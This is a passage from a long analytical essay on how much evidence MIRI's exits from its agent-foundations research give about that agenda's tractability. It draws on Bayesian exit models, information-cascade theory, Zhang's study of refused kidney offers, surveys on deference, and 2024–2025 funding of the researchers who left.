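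Christiano also questioned whether Yudkowsky had special insight into how research advances. He cited two of Yudkowsky's predictions, that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Both predictions now look wrong. But two predictions are a small sample, and Christiano said he had mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them. He had also built his career on approaches that Yudkowsky considered hopeless. His strongest point is the one about the effort spent so far, because it does not depend on who is the better judge of research.

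A model from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* puts that point about effort into figures. The project, an Oxford group that worked on how to choose between causes, considered one-off problems for which nobody can guess the required effort even to within a factor of ten. As a rough approximation for such problems, it proposed that every doubling of the total effort has the same chance of bringing success. If the solution could plausibly take anything from *x* to *y* units of work, the chance of having found it by the time people have spent *z* units is

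log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose a problem, if it is solvable, would take between 10 and 10,240 researcher-years, with a 10 percent chance of being solved in each of the ten doublings in that range. Eight people working for ten years put in 80 researcher-years, three doublings above the minimum, so they would have a 30 percent chance of solving it if it is solvable. If they fail, a reader who gave even odds that the problem was solvable should lower that estimate to about 41 percent, a noticeable drop but far from a refutation.

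On the same assumptions, and if the problem is solvable, the same eight people would have about a 23 percent chance of success with 20 more years of work, and about an 8 percent chance with 5 more years. The effect of a shorter deadline therefore does not depend on the assumption of a constant rate. The Global Priorities Project acknowledged a weakness in the model, which is that researchers usually learn more from their work than that they have not finished. Their failure should count for more if they discover that every route runs into the same obstacle, and for less if they have only tried a few ideas.

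Recent examples from mathematics show that one expert's failure to solve a problem can be weak evidence that the problem is hard. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Timothy Gowers twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve on its first attempt a problem on which he had spent considerable time. Gowers has won the Fields Medal, so he hardly lacked ability, and the problems were easier than his experience with them suggested.

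Outsiders have more reason to trust an insider's verdict when it rests on private results. Soares's 2020 verdict on the 2017 directions rested on work that MIRI had kept internal. Outsiders have almost no other evidence about that programme, so they should give his verdict considerable weight. Much less of the evidence about agent foundations was private. A reader with enough mathematics can judge the public work on logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism without relying on the opinions of MIRI's leaders.

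An exit is also more informative if the proponent had strong reasons to stay. Salary, reputation and years of public commitment all make people reluctant to leave, and they rarely overcome that reluctance when the work is going well. Suppose that, because of this reluctance, a proponent would leave a tractable agenda with probability 0.05 and an intractable one with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 0.125, and an exit lowers the estimated probability that the agenda is tractable from 0.20 to about 0.03.

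MIRI's 2020 announcement has some of this character, since in it MIRI told supporters that several years of work had mostly come to nothing and that no replacement was ready. The June 2024 exit was easier for the people who decided on it, because they kept their positions and already had another strategy. MIRI also changes strategy unusually readily. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly on building communities before it took up agent foundations, and it said that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it. This is an admirable habit, but a group that changes course every few years is fairly likely to leave any given agenda, including a good one.

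Fatigue would weaken the evidence in a similar way, because people tire of long projects whether or not the projects are sound. MIRI doesn't mention fatigue in any of its announcements, so this explanation is a guess. It also would not be completely separate from slow progress, which is one of the things that wear researchers out.

A change in comparative advantage is a better-supported explanation. Once MIRI aimed for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, it had good reason to move its leaders' attention away from mathematics, however promising the mathematics was. One MIRI staff member publicly disagreed about where its advantage lay, which suggests that at least some of the people involved found the choice close.

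The new strategy explains the shift of attention better than the end of all support. Leadership considered fiscal sponsorship, which would have taken less of their time than running the team, so turning it down is a little more informative than a move to policy alone would have been. The staff member's remark about too little hope in agent foundations in particular also makes the exit more informative. It seems reasonable to place the June 2024 exit between the two original examples, perhaps with a probability of 0.5 if the agenda was tractable and 0.8 if it was not.

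| Illustrative case | P(exit) if tractable | P(exit) if not | Estimate after an exit | Estimate if the proponent stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reason to leave | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Strong outside reason to leave | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Leaving is very costly | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Outside reason, but cheaper support also ended | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

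*Every case starts from an estimate of 0.20.*

### When the proponent is pessimistic about everything

When a proponent leaves an agenda because they have lost hope in every research agenda, their exit does little to help someone choose between agendas. The proponent would have left this one whether it was the best or the worst, so the likelihood ratio of the exit is close to 1 on the question of which agenda is better.

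Suppose a reader gives agenda A a 20 percent chance of success and agenda B a 10 percent chance. The reader then learns that a respected researcher thinks present-day humans aren't capable enough to solve alignment by any method, and so halves both estimates. A is now at 10 percent and B at 5 percent, so A is still twice as promising. The reader has a new reason to consider leaving technical research altogether, but not to move from A to B.

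MIRI's pessimism was mostly of this general kind. It rated every other plan it knew of below policy, and it saw the alignment field as working mostly on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". Those judgments don't support replacing agent foundations with, say, interpretability.

A few of MIRI's statements did compare options. MIRI said that it was a fan of Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit, and often directed researchers and engineers there if they did not fit MIRI's unusual niches. The staff member's comment specifically about agent foundations was also a comparison. Such short remarks are more informative to someone choosing an agenda than pages of general pessimism, and it is a pity that MIRI published so few of them with reasons.

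Pessimism about time is a partial exception, because a short deadline hurts slow agendas more than fast ones. Over 20 years, an agenda with a breakthrough rate of 3 percent a year has about a 45 percent chance of a breakthrough, and one with a rate of 15 percent has about a 95 percent chance, so the faster agenda is roughly twice as promising. Over 5 years the chances are about 14 and 53 percent, so the faster agenda is nearly four times as promising. But a reader can make this adjustment from any forecast of AI progress, without a proponent's exit.

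### Several exits with one cause

A whole team's departure is stronger evidence than one person's only if the members decided independently. If five people each decide independently to leave, a reader can apply the ratio of 0.375 to each departure, and an estimate of 0.20 falls to about 0.002. If one director closed the team, the reader has seen one decision, and the estimate should fall only to 0.09.

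Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem of combining sources whose errors are related. They showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate sources all have the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, and they are worth

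*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.8, five sources are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of additional sources can bring the total above 1.25. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the opinions of ten similar experts may contain only as much information as those of two or three independent ones. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of between roughly 0.26 and 0.44, which is not an extreme value for people who read the same papers and talk to one another.

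The correlation at MIRI was probably higher. Soares and Yudkowsky had worked together for years, shared much of their picture of the danger, and announced their loss of hope jointly. Their two opinions are stronger evidence than one, but probably not by much. The researchers' departures in June 2024 are not additional evidence against the agenda, because they resulted from the leaders' decision. The decisions of 2017, 2020 and 2024 should not count as three separate findings either, since a worry about time contributed to each. A later exit adds real evidence only if it rests on something new, such as three more years of slow progress.

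### An exchange about less-funded approaches

A LessWrong discussion shows how people use this evidence in practice. It began with a post arguing that alignment research may do more to help companies build AI than to make AI safe. One commenter replied that this objection applied to well-funded work such as interpretability, evaluations and protection against jailbreaks, but not to other approaches with less money and fewer staff.

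Another participant replied by citing MIRI, which they said had stopped all funding of safety research because the work could not produce results quickly enough, even though it had plenty of money in reserve to continue. They added that MIRI had been the first funder in the field, and argued that its experience and track record meant its assessment should have "some bearing" on any discussion of less-funded approaches.

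The commenter who had defended those approaches agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI used to fund would probably not yield many useful results, but rejected the step from there to agent foundations in general. The commenter was optimistic about four other lines of work:

- natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same high-level concepts
- singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what a neural network learns as it trains
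- computational mechanics, which asks how much a system must remember about the past in order to predict the future
- incomplete preferences, the study of agents that do not rank every pair of options.

To the commenter's knowledge, only natural abstractions had been on Soares's or Yudkowsky's radar.

The participant who cited MIRI was partly wrong about the history, since MIRI kept supporting a small amount of technical research. The point about money is fair, because MIRI's reserves rule out a lack of funds as an innocent explanation for the exit. MIRI's new strategy could still explain it, since that strategy would have led MIRI to spend its reserves elsewhere anyway.

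The reply is right about methods. If MIRI's leaders never examined singular learning theory, they were equally likely to close their own team whether or not the theory is tractable, so the exit is no evidence either way. But MIRI's argument that time is short does apply to all four lines of research if they are about as slow as the work MIRI gave up. Anyone who accepts short timelines should apply that argument to those lines, and just as strictly to slow research that is well funded.

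One could still answer that good judges of research would have noticed these lines if they were promising. The defender expected a reply like this, and suggested that the real disagreement might be about how well Soares and Yudkowsky judge research directions, and so about how far to defer to them. The defender also recommended arguing for a conclusion directly instead of citing an organisation, and thought that anyone who could not defend MIRI's position without referring to MIRI should trust that position much less. This is sound advice because a person needs to know why MIRI lost hope to check whether each reason holds for computational mechanics.

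## How news of an exit is misread and copied

Most people probably learn of an exit from a sentence in somebody else's comment, not from the proponent's announcement. That sentence can easily leave out which work the proponent is leaving, why, how soon they think they need results, and what they would rather do instead. Each of these details affects how far a reader should lower their estimate. In the earlier illustrative figures, a reader who hears only the bare news of an exit lowers an estimate of 0.20 to 0.09, while one who also knows MIRI's circumstances lowers it only to 0.14. Someone who hears the bare news from three people and treats it as three separate findings would end at about 0.01.

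### A misreading in 2020

After MIRI's December 2020 update, a forum user opened a discussion thread by writing that MIRI was "giving up on their current approach to agent foundations". A commenter instead understood the update to mean that MIRI had dropped a secret attempt at a kind of AI not based on existing machine learning, and was still pursuing agent foundations.

Someone replied by quoting the update, in which MIRI was "regrouping", was looking for plans that might still work, and might commit to an entirely new approach. To this person, it sounded as if MIRI was putting most of its effort into something totally new, which might not even address the same problems as its pre-2017 research.

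A MIRI employee then clarified that MIRI was scaling back the research directions it had started in 2017, but not its projects on agent foundations and embedded agency.

The original poster thanked the employee and explained that they had used "agent foundations" in the broad sense. They meant that MIRI was moving away from the approach to understanding agency that it had thought most promising, not that it had abandoned the specific agenda of 2014.

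This defence is reasonable, because Soares had described the 2017 work as a new angle on the same sort of problem, and in the broad sense MIRI was giving up its favoured approach. In the narrow sense the sentence was false, and a reader could not tell which sense the author intended. The employee accepted the explanation and suggested that "agency foundations" might have been a better name, because MIRI wanted to understand the components of agency rather than build an AI that was an agent in every respect. That name would have prevented a different confusion but not this one, since it also has a broad and a narrow reading.

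The misunderstanding lasted only a few comments because a MIRI employee happened to join in. Anyone who repeated the opening post elsewhere would have passed on the sentence without the correction.

In 2020, Soares used the word "failed" only for the 2017 directions, to explain a change of priorities. Someone later wrote in a forum discussion that Yudkowsky and Soares "feel that their past alignment research efforts failed". This wording covers all their past research, so a newcomer could easily take it to mean that agent foundations had proved intractable. It may still be a fair account of how the two men felt, but it is a restatement and contains no new evidence about the research.

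One reader was a little surprised by the claim. They had thought MIRI's strategy still centred on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. They saw logical induction and decision theory as technical parts of that plan. Someone who believed this would probably take "failed" to refer to the wrong programme.

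### Shorter versions of the 2024 decision

MIRI's strategy post of January 2024 included all four details, but shorter versions soon omitted some of them. In a follow-up post on communications, MIRI wrote that it had "pivoted" to put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Readers had to follow a link to find the reasons. Technical governance research includes studying how governments could check that developers keep to an agreement.

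The Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk post, attaches automatic summaries to some posts. The one-sentence summary of MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) described a shift from technical alignment research to public communication and policy. It mentioned MIRI's financial reserves but not the research MIRI was continuing.

In December 2024 a reader asked in the thread *What is MIRI currently doing?* what MIRI had done over the past twelve months. A member of its communications team answered that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". The participant who cited MIRI in the exchange about less-funded approaches gave an even simpler account, saying that MIRI had stopped all funding of safety research.

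| Version | Which work? | Why? | How soon? | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 strategy post | Research continues at lower priority | Slow research, receptive public | Before smarter-than-human AI | Policy, which MIRI thought likelier to succeed |
| MIRI's one-sentence version | Alignment research ranks lower | Only through a link | Missing | Policy, communications and governance research |
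| Automatic overview | Focus moves away from alignment research | Missing | Missing | Communication and policy, with no estimate of success |
| Forum participant's version | All safety research ends | Results come too slowly | "Quickly enough", with no date | Missing |

These writers could have left out the conditions without being careless, because a summary has to omit something and MIRI's move is more newsworthy than the conditions attached to it. A reader who sees only the move has to guess the reason for it, and other people then see what that reader does.

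### How hidden reasons start a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses an economic model to show that sensible people who can see one another's choices, but not the reasons for them, soon start to ignore what they know themselves. The result is an information cascade, a run of choices that carry no new information because each person would have made the same choice whatever they privately thought.

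Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to work on an agenda that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each studies it privately and judges it correctly with probability *p*, here 0.7. Each also sees whether earlier researchers joined, and tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced.

- Ana decides first and has only her own verdict, so she follows it.
- Ben can work out Ana's verdict from her choice. If his agrees, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two verdicts cancel and he tosses a coin.
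- Carla sees both choices. If Ana and Ben both stayed out, she stays out too, even if her own verdict is favourable.

The arithmetic supports Carla's decision, even though the decision looks timid. If the agenda is good, Ana stays out with probability 0.3. Ben then stays out with probability 0.65, either because his verdict is unfavourable (0.3) or because it is favourable and the coin goes against it (0.7 × 0.5). The chance that both stay out of a good agenda is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. For a bad agenda, the same steps give 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595.

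After two refusals, the odds that the agenda is good are therefore 0.195/0.595, or about 0.33. If Carla's own verdict is favourable, it multiplies these odds by 0.7/0.3, raising them to about 0.76. The agenda is still more likely bad than good, so she stays out.

Dan, who comes next, sees three refusals. He knows that Carla would have stayed out anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in exactly her position, as is everyone after him. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of the theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes the outcome as a complete blockage of learning.

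For a good agenda, Ana and Ben both stay out with probability 0.195, both join with probability 0.595, and split with probability 0.21. After a split their choices cancel, and the next person starts afresh in Ana's place. The share of cascades that end with everyone wrongly staying out is therefore

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247,

or about a quarter. For any accuracy *p*, the share is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

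By symmetry, the chance that everyone wrongly joins a bad agenda is the same. One researcher working alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so a thousand who copy one another do only slightly better. If eleven of them instead pooled their private judgments and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

| Accuracy of each verdict | One person alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | The majority of 11 pooled verdicts is wrong |
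|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

Cascades also start quickly. With *p* = 0.7, there is a 79 percent chance that a cascade has started after the first two people decide. Even when private verdicts are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people decide is below 0.1 percent.

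An exit by a leading group can make the field more likely to be wrong, because the first person to move is also the best informed, which gives others a reason to copy. Suppose Ana's accuracy is 0.71 and everyone else's is 0.70. Ben should follow her whenever they disagree, so everyone copies Ana and the whole field is wrong 29 percent of the time. If her accuracy were slightly lower, at 0.69, Ben would trust himself, later people would learn something from his choice, and the share of wrong cascades would drop to about 20 percent.

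Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it often unrealistic for one leader to decide everything, but they expected leaders to have disproportionate influence. In science, they expected a theory's acceptance to depend on the reputation of its early exponents, because even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory. If they are right, an agenda that gained acceptance partly through MIRI's reputation should be vulnerable when MIRI withdraws.

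Real research differs from the model in ways that should weaken cascades. Researchers have different skills, so an agenda that is wrong for Ana may suit Carla. They can also give an agenda one day a week, which reveals more about what they think than the all-or-nothing choice in the model. Most importantly, researchers can ask one another for reasons. Patients on the kidney waiting list can't do this, so the list is a better test of the theory.

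### Refused kidneys

The US organ system offers each kidney from a deceased donor to a queue of compatible patients, one at a time, until someone accepts it. A patient far down the queue knows that everyone ahead refused, but not why. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied 9,384 such decisions by 338 patients in Texas, involving 275 kidneys of blood type A that were all eventually accepted. Patients accepted only 2.9 percent of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th patient in the queue.

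Zhang first compared the two kidneys from each of 58 donors. The kidney that was accepted sooner went on average to the 30th patient, and the other went to the 45th. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because she sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted first, so chance alone would produce some gap.

In a regression that adjusted for the recorded features of kidneys and patients, each earlier refusal of a kidney was associated with about 1.4 percent lower odds of acceptance. After 30 refusals, the odds were about a third lower.

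Zhang then built a model in which each patient has a private opinion of the kidney, for example from a doctor, and also learns from earlier refusals. The model accounted for how long the kidney had been on ice and the patient's chance of a better offer later. The obvious rival explanation is that all the patients knew something bad about the kidney that was missing from the data. She also fitted a model based on this explanation, and it matched the decisions significantly less well, although this test depends on her assumptions about how quality and private opinions vary.

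Finally, she simulated 10,000 kidneys under three conditions. She counted a decision as correct if the patient would have made it with full knowledge of the kidney's quality.

| What each patient knows | Correct decisions | Refuses a kidney worth accepting | Accepts a kidney worth refusing | Total benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own private opinion | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
| Own opinion, and that everyone ahead refused | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
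| Own opinion, and the opinions of everyone ahead | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

*Full knowledge of quality would give a total benefit of 102.6 on the same scale.*

Patients who learned from refusals did better overall than patients who ignored them, so these results don't support ignoring an exit. Patients who learned from refusals almost never took a bad kidney, but they made a different mistake by turning down many good ones. A research field that copies exits would probably avoid most hopeless agendas but also lose some good ones. Patients who knew the opinions behind the refusals avoided most mistakes of both kinds.

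How much a refusal reveals also depends on how choosy the patient is. Zhang found that a refusal at the very top of the queue sharply lowered later patients' opinion of a kidney, because unusually many patients there had a perfect tissue match and still said no. The next dozen or so patients could expect good offers later and nearly always refused, so their refusals revealed little. MIRI was also choosy after 2020, when it would make an idea its main focus only if it had significant hope in it. People who don't know how high that standard was will infer too much from agent foundations not meeting it.

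Copying should be weaker among researchers than among patients offered a kidney. Patients see only refusals, because the offers stop when somebody accepts. Researchers can also see who stays with an agenda, as Garrabrant's group intended to do. MIRI also published at least some of its reasons, while the patients were given none for the earlier refusals.

Forty refusals don't make a kidney worse, apart from the time lost, but an agenda with fewer researchers produces less and offers a newcomer fewer colleagues. Not joining can therefore be sensible even for someone who thinks the mathematics is sound.

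Zhang's study was also not an experiment. *Observational Learning*, by Cai, Chen and Fang, reports a restaurant experiment in which some customers saw a ranking of the most popular dishes. Demand for the top five rose by an average of 13 to 18 percent. They designed the trial to separate learning from the effect of drawing attention to a dish, so it is good evidence that people copy choices, although choosing a dish is very different from choosing a career.

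### Do alignment researchers defer?

Deference means adopting someone's conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. People in the alignment community discuss it unusually openly, and some ask one another directly whom they defer to. *Asking "who do you defer to?" feels like a simplification*, a forum comment, quotes the community's definition, which covers updating on what others seem to believe, whatever one thinks of their reasons, but not updating on a good idea.

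Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers take up or drop an agenda because of somebody else's verdict. The nearest evidence is an October 2022 survey about forecasts, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, the most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Yudkowsky, Christiano and two others came next.

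MIRI's stated reasons for its exit were mostly about time, so someone who adopts a forecast from Yudkowsky or Cotra also adopts much of the answer to whether slow research is worth starting. That person could check every theorem independently and still be deferring to others on whether to start the research.

The survey can't show how common this is. Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of forum users. The organisers did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each name, or define how much checking makes a view one's own. One commenter suspected that people with independent views had more incentive to respond, because it is "cool" to say that one has them. The same commenter suspected that some of the less popular names in the results defer to the popular ones. Another thought that some respondents might avoid admitting that they had no independent view.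 All three effects would make the survey understate deference.

MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, has generally not accepted participants without a mentor. Someone speaking for the programme described two ways it could go wrong: the field could fill with naive and overconfident opinions if nobody absorbs what experts know, or with people who never question the existing approaches if everybody defers to their mentors. One reader thought too little deference was the greater danger, because beginners who don't learn from experienced researchers end up relying on other beginners.

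This exchange shows that people close to researcher training considered deference enough of a risk to plan against. It doesn't include a count of researchers who chose an agenda because a mentor liked it.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* suggests that alignment researchers judge agendas with some independence. Those surveyed generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well, so they were evidently not just assuming that popular agendas must be good. But researchers can copy pessimism from each other as easily as optimism, and the survey doesn't show where this pessimism came from.

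In January 2024 a commenter on MIRI's strategy post predicted that the announcement would set off this kind of copying. The commenter called the pivot "probably a net negative", reasoning that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The commenter cited the approving comments as evidence, saying they came from people who probably had no political power but might have helped to solve the technical problem.

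Those comments are mixed evidence. One person admired the humility of "one of the original and most prestigious alignment research orgs", which suggests that MIRI's status affected how they took the news. Another had hoped for a while that MIRI would make this change, so they can't have copied that view from the announcement. A third agreed that research was not the best use of effort, but gave a reason, namely that human extinction might be only 5 to 20 years away. People can also applaud a pivot without leaving their own research. The prediction is plausible, since MIRI was the sort of well-informed leader that the cascade model describes, but the reader did not name anyone the news had put off.

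### What breaks a cascade

A long cascade is easier to break than it looks, because only the first few choices carry information. In the example with *p* = 0.7, the odds that the agenda is good stay at about 0.33 whether two people or two thousand have stayed out. If somebody then publishes a favourable test result, and the test is right more than about 57 percent of the time, the next person with a favourable private verdict has reason to join. That person's choice is informative again, even if the test is less reliable than a researcher's private judgment.

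Regular public results make a field more likely to settle on the right choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a line of a thousand people who decide in turn, each with a private verdict that is right 75 percent of the time. Without public information, the group settles on the right choice 81 percent of the time. An average of one public result along the way raises this to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent.

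A public result about an agenda could be a proof, a counterexample or an experiment that other groups can repeat. Even a clear negative result would be useful, because it would stop people from joining a bad agenda. An expert who arrives late can have a similar effect, since someone with better private information is more willing to go against the crowd.

A little evidence may not be enough to revive a field that has shrunk, though. In the model, an agenda is worth the same to each person however many others join, but an agenda with no colleagues or supervisors is worth less to a newcomer. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that conformity is harder to dislodge when people gain from doing what others do. A new theorem might therefore convince many readers that agent foundations deserves more work but lead few of them to join the field.

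Published reasons help most when they are specific enough for someone else to check. Another researcher can learn little from "too slow", and would learn far more from knowing which problem MIRI's leaders had expected to be solved by 2024, which approaches the team had tried, and where each one got stuck. The researcher could then discount the exit if their own approach avoids those obstacles, or save several years if it doesn't. In Zhang's simulation, sharing opinions raised the rate of correct decisions from 89 to 97 percent, even though each opinion was unreliable.

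Readers can also avoid starting cascades by reporting the opinion they held before they heard the news. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that a patient who wants a second medical opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said. A grantmaker could similarly collect reviewers' opinions of an agenda before any of them learns what the others think or what its proponent has decided.

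Polls of researchers could serve the same purpose for a whole field. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers and the wider community. The organisers had found that people had very different intuitions about where the community stood, so at least some were deferring, or objecting, to a consensus that didn't exist.

The organisers of a poll can also create the consensus they report. A forum user complained that this happened in one survey of AI safety leaders. By the user's account, the organisers chose guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of views, gave them memos by prominent people who held those views, polled them, and presented the answers as what leaders in the field believed. The user guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

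A better poll would ask each person for two estimates of an agenda's tractability, one based only on their own reading of the work and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The poll should average only the first estimates, because the second already include some of the other respondents' answers.

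## What happened to funding, jobs and output in agent foundations

A research agenda can shrink when a team leaves its organization, even if nobody changes their mind about the agenda. When the Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, its members lost their salaries, and newcomers could no longer apply to the best-known employer in the field. Researchers at a nonprofit also rely on colleagues to raise money, keep the accounts, edit drafts and find readers. Until somebody takes over these jobs, the researchers have to do them and have less time for mathematics.

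When researchers lose their jobs, the resulting drop in output can look like evidence against the agenda. Suppose five researchers together publish ten papers a year, then lose their employer and each spend 40 percent of their time applying for jobs and grants. They will publish about six papers a year. A donor who sees only the drop may conclude that the ideas are running out and give less, so the researchers have to write more applications.

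### The researchers after June 2024

Demski gave the fullest account, posting as abramdemski in August 2024. He wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He had lost months of research time to MIRI's decision process, and then more to grant and job applications. For the sake of his sanity, he had mostly stopped worrying about money and gone back to research. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly what he was doing, so he expected to continue with agent foundations, mainly the tiling problem of when one intelligence can trust another.

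Demski had also set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pay a monthly sum, because he preferred money from people who valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications. One reader thought a full salary for an alignment researcher would be $10,000 a month, which would have taken 200 supporters at his highest level, then $50 a month. He added a $500 level and somebody promptly took it, but he would still have needed 20 supporters at that level. Another reader suggested adding a page on Manifund, a funding platform through which US taxpayers could deduct their gifts from taxable income. Gifts to MIRI, a US charity, had always been deductible, so supporting Demski's work could cost donors more after he left, even if their opinion of it had not changed.

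Leaving let him work more openly. Secret research had left him somewhat burned out, and he found it hard to see how it could have a positive impact. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if the researchers came up with a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what that would be. He also thought the lack of outside feedback slowed secret research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to post more, perhaps write academic papers, and open some of his research calls to the public. Public output could therefore rise after an exit even while the researchers have less time to work.

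Other people found employers or grants. In mid-2024 ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, as MIRI moved away from mathematical work. The sister project supports Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which studies agents using the mathematical theory of machine learning. For that half-year, the project reported promising directions but no additional concrete outputs. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, received the largest grant in this area that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. He posted new research in July 2026.

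Garrabrant is harder to track. Only one of the first 175 posts on LessWrong's tag page for agent foundations is under his name, and it dates from 2018. That page doesn't show who wrote joint posts, and some researchers rarely post on forums, so this is poor evidence that he stopped working on agent foundations.

### Independence and who pays for it

The reader who had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but later came to favour independence, spent a few weeks helping the team's members find a fiscal sponsor. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, this reader reported that the plan would probably work for most of them, but that the team had not yet chosen leaders or an agenda. Another commenter replied that the team shouldn't try hard to settle on an agenda, and that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers was the right place to start. The first reader mostly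 agreed.

Another reader thought independence helped both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial political positions without tying them to the research, and the researchers could more easily raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. This is a good argument if such donors exist and will fund mathematics, but independence does little to help a researcher whose main donors already supported MIRI.

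The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives some idea of who paid. The fund recommended grants worth $34.33 million in its 2025 round, all for the same donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Six of the recipients worked on agent foundations in the broad sense:

| Recipient | Work | Recommended in 2025 | Charity receiving the money |
|---|---|---|---|
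| Sam Eisenstat | His own research programme | $593,000 | Half MIRI, half Ashgro |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| AFFINE | Building a network of researchers, in two grants | $244,000 | Ashgro |
| James Payor | His own research, including on tiling | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| CORAL | Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | $140,000 | Ashgro |
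| Live Theory | How AI might change theoretical research | $128,000 | Epistea |
| Total | | $1,565,000 | |

*$70,000 of the Live Theory grant depended on matching donations. Payor had already received $210,000 in advance, slightly more than the final recommendation.*

The total is about 4.6 percent of the round. At $10,000 a month each, it would pay 13 researchers for a year, before any other costs. What to count is a matter of judgment. A looser definition might include Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory and was recommended $276,000. It might also include the programme Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which was recommended about $1 million, nearly all of it conditional on matching donations.

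Tallinn was also funding MIRI in the same round, so these grants aren't evidence that independence brought in new donors. The fund recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, slightly more than for the six recipients together, although most of it depended on MIRI raising matching donations. The researchers had solved the problem of legal status by 2025, since the list shows that each could take a grant through an existing charity. MIRI was that charity for half of Eisenstat's grant, so it was still willing to handle money for at least one mathematician in this area a year after it parted ways with the team.

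Two of MIRI's leaders, Soares and Bourgon, were also among the six evaluators on the round's Main Track, which recommended about $623,000 for these six recipients, or 4.2 percent of the money it allocated. The Freedom Track, where neither was an evaluator, gave the same recipients a similar share, about 4.6 percent. The fund did not publish each evaluator's figures, so one can't tell how Soares and Bourgon rated the projects.

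The fund's method may help an unfashionable agenda. Evaluators estimate how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much to rely on each evaluator. The fund designed this system to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone likes. In the cascade model, a researcher with a favourable private opinion still follows the crowd, whereas here one enthusiastic evaluator can direct money to a project that the others would pass over. The grants are therefore evidence that somebody on the panel thought well of agent foundations, but not that the panel as a whole did.

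AFFINE (the Agent Foundations Field Network) is the recipient closest to the new home that people discussed in 2024. Its two grants made up 0.7 percent of the round. By June 2026 it had broadened. In a funding request, AFFINE describes itself as a month-long seminar on AI alignment, for a field that has not yet agreed on its basic concepts. The organisers believe that incentives push researchers toward crisp, easily explained problems, and that work on these will not fill the gaps in anyone's understanding. They had held one seminar in the Czech Republic, with thirty fellows and Demski among the mentors. A second was due the following January, and they eventually wanted a permanent hub that would start new research organisations.

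The organisers were asking for enough to pay the core team the minimum wage for two months. They reported an overwhelmingly positive response from participants, but people who have just spent a month together are usually positive, and the organisers were trying to raise money. A better measure of the seminar's success would be how many of the thirty are still working on these problems a year later. Still, thirty people is a large intake for an agenda in which Arb Research's survey listed only eight active researchers in 2025.

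### Did other people's work fall?

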